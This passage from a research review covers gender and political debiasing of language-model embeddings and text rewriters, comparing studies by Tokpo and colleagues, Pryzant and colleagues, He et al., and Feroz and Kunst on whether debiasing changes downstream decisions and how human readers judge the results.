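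The missing comparison would not be difficult to run. Researchers could keep the autoencoder, the frozen embeddings and the reconstruction loss, and replace the HSIC with the loss of a frozen gender classifier whose target is a probability of 0.5. New probes would then show how much more gender information remains when the detector cannot change. In a separate run, researchers could keep the HSIC but replace the reconstruction loss with cosine similarity to the original embedding, using an encoder whose output is the same size. That would measure how much content is lost because the dual objective also rewards keeping the bias.

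## Effects on decisions and on human readers

Job applicants and readers see a decision or a rewritten text, not the embedding, so debiasing the embedding helps them only if it changes that decision or text.

### Debiased models that keep their stereotypes

Tokpo, Calders and two colleagues later examined whether debiasing a language model resolves its bias or only masks it. Their University of Antwerp study, *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle et al., 2023), applied three published debiasing methods to BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a more compact relative of BERT.

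Context-debias, Sent-debias and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) do not use a frozen bias classifier, but Context-debias comes close to the dual objective. It retrains the model on a weighted sum of two losses. One pushes the vectors of words such as "nurse" towards right angles with those of gendered words such as "she", and the other penalises distance from the original vectors. Sent-debias subtracts the main gender directions from the model's output without retraining it. CDA trains the model on extra copies of its training text with the gendered words swapped.

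The probe is a linear classifier trained to distinguish feminine words such as "mother" from masculine ones such as "king". Tokpo and colleagues then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences without gendered words. Accuracy is how often the probe assigns the stereotyped gender, and confidence is the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5.

| | BERT accuracy (%) | BERT confidence | ALBERT accuracy (%) | ALBERT confidence |
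|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 0.20 | 83 | 0.33 |
| Context-debias | 62 | 0.16 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Sent-debias | 76 | 0.02 | 82 | 0.02 |
| CDA | 75 | 0.16 | 63 | 0.12 |

After Sent-debias, the probe's probabilities are close to 50% for every word, but they still favor the stereotyped gender about as often as before. A later classifier could amplify that small difference by using larger weights. Context-debias did better than its 62% score suggests, because the published lists contain 30 masculine and 21 feminine stereotypes, so calling every word masculine would score 59% if each word counted equally.

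Standard bias measures gave conflicting results about which method had worked. On BERT, Context-debias lowered the SEAT effect size from 1.68 to 0.26, while Sent-debias left it unchanged. A second measure is how strongly the model prefers one gender's words when it fills the blank in sentences such as "_ is a doctor". Sent-debias lowered this score from 1.30 to 0.51, but Context-debias raised it to 1.65. Anyone who had checked only SEAT would have picked Context-debias despite this increase. Only CDA reduced bias on both measures.

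### What happened to the decisions

Tokpo and colleagues then fine-tuned every version of each model on two tasks: predicting professions from biographies and detecting toxic comments in the Jigsaw data. They measured the recognition gap, which is the difference between women and men in the rate of correctly recognised cases. They also swapped the gendered words in each test text and measured how much the predicted probability changed. These are the results for BERT:

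| | Biographies: recognition gap | Biographies: change after swap | Comments: recognition gap | Comments: change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.116 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.115 |
| Original, swapped copies in task data | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
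| CDA, swapped copies in task data | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

On biographies, no debiasing method on its own changed the recognition gap by more than 0.005, which is smaller than the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03. Context-debias had removed the most gender associations from BERT's word vectors, but it made no difference to the decisions. Fine-tuning may have restored those associations, since the biographies themselves link gender with profession.

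Sent-debias nearly eliminated the effect of swapping gendered words on the classifier's output but did not change the recognition gap. Swapping "she" for "he" tests only the gendered words, while real biographies of women and men also differ in other ways. Park and Cho's error gaps showed the same difference between swapped and original tweets.

Adding swapped copies to the task's own training data worked better than any of the three methods, even when the model itself had not been debiased. The benefit is clear for sensitivity to swapped words but within the margin of error for the recognition gap on biographies. Tokpo and colleagues recommend both debiasing the model and changing the task data.

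### A study in which decisions improved

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* reports a better result with the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. Its method trains a model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with the answers "women" and "men". The loss lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises the probability of the other, and penalises the squared difference between the two. A fourth term keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself on neutral prompts.

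The penalty on the difference gives training a stopping point. Without it, Gemma's probability for the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to 0%, a larger imbalance in the opposite direction. The frozen detector in the two-dimensional example caused a milder overshoot of the same kind. With the penalty, the gap between the two answers shrank by 85% to 93% in the three models.

The study then used each model as a frozen encoder to embed records from three datasets, which were first converted to text. It trained logistic regression on the embeddings to predict employment, income or credit risk. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, it measured the gaps between women and men in accuracy, positive rates and error rates. Of these 27 gaps, 24 shrank, and accuracy barely changed. All three exceptions came from Gemma on the credit data.

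Most of the improvements are small. The gap in positive rates fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 5% of its original size. On the income data, it stayed at about 30 points for all three models. The records state each person's sex, so balanced answers to questions about loans don't stop the later classifier from using that information. When the models themselves were fine-tuned as classifiers, 23 of 27 gaps shrank, but Llama's gap in positive rates on the credit data more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

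On the employment records, combining the method with swapped copies of the task data narrowed the gap in positive rates much more than either did alone. For Llama's embeddings, the gap was 8.4 points originally, 7.1 after debiasing the model, 8.0 with swapped copies and 1.4 with both. The pattern was the same for Gemma and Phi, but on the credit data the combination sometimes widened the gap.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that large changes inside a model produced small changes in decisions, and that some of the best results came from also changing the task data. The newer study may have had more success because its training questions, like the income and credit decisions, were about money, whereas the Antwerp study's methods relied on general word lists. Neither study tested a frozen bias detector. There is also no direct evidence here about hiring,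 because Yadav's audit of job-matching encoders measured their embeddings and not the rankings they produce.

### How readers judge neutralised text

For a rewriting tool, the comparable test is whether people find the new text less biased and still faithful. Tokpo and Calders reported only automatic scores, but Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues had earlier asked people, in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). They collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, before and after an editor had made them more neutral, and trained two systems on the pairs in which the editor had changed one word. In the modular system, a detector estimates how biased each word is and steers a second network that edits the sentence. The concurrent system does both jobs in one network.

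Crowdworkers who had passed a test on recognising bias compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which. In the table, the bias score runs from −2 to 2, and a negative score means the edited version seemed less biased. The meaning score runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the biased word | −0.32 | 1.11 |
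| Modular system | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Concurrent system | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editors | −0.55 | 1.13 |

The editors removed the most bias and also changed the meaning the most. Readers apparently count part of the bias as part of the meaning, so a rewrite with a perfect content score probably still contains some of the bias.

The raters agreed only moderately on bias (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less on meaning (0.33). Automatic scores were a poor substitute for their ratings. BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with the editor's version, correlated at only 0.16 with the ratings of meaning. In a separate test, crowdworkers were right 54.3% of the time when picking out the word the editor had changed, and the best detector was right 75.9% of the time. A detector can therefore learn standards that experienced editors hold but many readers don't share or don't notice.

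A second early system is closer to the dual objective. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) rewrites sentences from reference letters for a graduate programme. It masks the words that most reveal the applicant's gender and uses a language model to fill the gaps. As the model writes, the system repeatedly adjusts the model's internal vectors along the gradient of a gender classifier, until the classifier assigns about equal probability to female and male.

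A gender classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% on the original sentences to 51.6% on the rewritten ones, while the accuracy of predicting admission barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.0%. Predicting admission is evidently a weak test of whether the important content survived, because a version without the masking step produced sentences almost unrelated to the originals and still scored 58.7%.

The outputs are mixed. A "lovely girl" who was "really popular in classroom" became a "young student" who "really shine in classroom", which keeps the praise. In another sentence, "Her" became the invented name "Heragur's". He et al. inspected outputs by hand and found the automatic scores roughly matched their impressions, but they ran no formal study with readers. They warn that removing bias can also remove meaningful information, and suggest that someone, such as the letter's writer, check each result.

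### Rewriting news with a language model

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, May 2026) measured how such rewriting affects its intended audience. It used ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal US outlet MSNBC, chosen because conservatives trusted them least in a pretest. OpenAI's o3-mini model then rewrote them in two ways.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences in "a conservative communication style". In its version, the act was "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the policy's stated purpose was simpler hiring regulations.

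The first experiment had 176 conservative participants, and the second had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Each person saw all ten headlines in a random mix of original and rewritten versions. Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini play each participant, giving it that person's age, gender, race and attitudes. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

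| | Word swaps: readers | Word swaps: simulated | Reframing: readers | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Swapping words had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. A separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side did rate the new ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 instead of 63.1 out of 100, but the difference was too small to matter to someone reading a single headline. This counts against systems that replace a few words and copy the rest, as Tokpo and Calders' does, although gendered words in a job advertisement may affect readers differently from charged words in political news.

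Reframing improved all four ratings among conservatives, by less than half a point each. Liberals rated the reframed headlines slightly more trustworthy and no worse on the other ratings.

Some of this gain may come from changing the claim itself. Saying that others view an order as permitting discrimination is weaker than saying that it does permit it. Conservative raters who compared the versions reported a change in the factual claims in 24.0% of their judgments on the word swaps and 38.1% of those on the reframed headlines. Feroz and Kunst found the same effects after adjusting for how similar in meaning each pair was, but that adjustment doesn't show whether reframing worked better on the headlines whose meaning changed more.

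### Simulated readers as judges

The simulated readers responded to the word swaps that real readers ignored. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and all six models predicted significant improvements on every rating in both experiments. For the reframed headlines, the models predicted the direction of the effect correctly but usually overestimated its size. Three of them also predicted that liberals would react badly.

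All six also wrongly predicted larger effects among people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, the rewriting worked best on those with little trust in the media.

A developer who relied on these simulations would have released the word-swapping version. This mistake is similar to trusting a frozen detector's neutral score, because in both cases a model's output favors a change that people may not notice. The six models are no longer current, and newer ones may predict readers' reactions better. But the newer models in this group were not reliably better. GPT-5 overestimated the effects of reframing more than any of the others on three of the four ratings.

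### Whether prompting replaces edited embeddings

Prompting has removed most of the reason to train a debiased embedding for rewriting text. Feroz and Kunst gave o3-mini a task, eight rules and three examples, and needed no bias classifier, labelled training set or decoder that might decode an altered vector incorrectly. A prompt can also specify what to keep, such as legitimate criticism, which is hard to express as a cosine. People still need to check the rewritten text, as they would the output of a system with a dual objective.

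Search and matching systems differ because they compare vectors, not finished sentences. An employer could have a language model neutralise every CV before embedding it, but the encoder may still pick up indirect clues, as the encoders did in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys' study of synthetic CVs. Rewriting also doesn't remove associations that the encoder itself adds.

A third option is to skip the embedding and instruct a language model to make the decision fairly. *Bias after Prompting* found that none of the debiasing prompts it tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. It measured how much more often four open models chose an occupation as the answer when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she". In Llama 3 70B, an ordinary prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10%. Yet in all four models, the occupations with the strongest bias before prompting tended to have the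 strongest bias afterwards, with correlations of at least 0.94.

These are correlations in models from 2023 and 2024, and the study makes no claim about causes. The test with Chilean surnames found no reliable link between associations and decisions in current models. An organisation that replaces its embeddings with prompts therefore has to test the decisions again.

### When the attribute is the content

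Unlike the earlier examples, some sentences need the protected attribute to make their point. In a comment about an article "disparaging women as idiots", Tokpo and Calders' system replaced "women" with "them", and nothing else in the sentence identifies who "they" are. The comment was about how people react to insults against women in particular, and the rewritten version loses that point. A detector that responds to gendered words would still score the change as an improvement.

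Complaints of sexism can also lose their meaning when gender is removed. If an employee writes, "My manager says women can't handle night shifts," replacing "women" with "people" turns a report of discrimination into a report that the manager has a low opinion of everyone. An encoder that has learned to hide gender can cause a similar loss without changing the text. If a company uses that encoder to make complaints searchable, a search for sexism may miss this one.

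In medical notes, the attribute often can't be separated from the facts. A note that mentions a pregnancy almost always reveals the patient's sex, so an embedding with no leakage about sex would also have to hide the pregnancy, which a doctor looking for similar cases needs to find. The theory's minimum loss of content is highest in such cases, and no choice of λ avoids it. The better options are to keep the attribute and control how decisions use it, or to remove only the information about it that the diagnosis does not already reveal.

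Debiasing can defeat the purpose of a text about diversity. "Women hold 12% of our engineering posts" makes no sense if "women" is replaced with "people". Tokpo and Calders caution that the training labels define what counts as "biased", and a label that suits job advertisements may be wrong for a report on diversity.

The same problem arises with other kinds of bias. Pryzant and colleagues' system changed "exploitation" of leased labour to "actions", where the Wikipedia editor had written "use". When a user told the system to change "massacre", it substituted "incident". Whether "massacre" is slanted or accurate depends on what happened, which can't be determined from the sentence alone. Pryzant and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking so that a system would keep a loaded word when it is accurate.

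Even the lists that define gender contain debatable choices. Tokpo and colleagues' list of feminine stereotypes includes "chairperson", a word many people use because it is gender-neutral. Their lists of gendered words put "lesbian" with the feminine words and "gay" with the masculine ones, so the probe learns to treat sexual orientation as a sign of gender.

Both Antwerp papers also treat gender as binary, which they attribute to a lack of data and acknowledge as a limitation. This affects what "neutral" can mean, because a detector trained only on the classes "female" and "male" may score a biography of a non-binary person who uses "they" close to 0.5. The biography would then be treated like a text with no information about gender, although the pronoun may reveal a great deal about that person. A probe trained on the same two labels would not detect the leak either.

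The loss from He et al. works with any number of classes, and they used it with four groups of nationalities. But a classifier needs labelled examples of every group it is supposed to protect, and Tokpo and Calders found few examples that included non-binary people.
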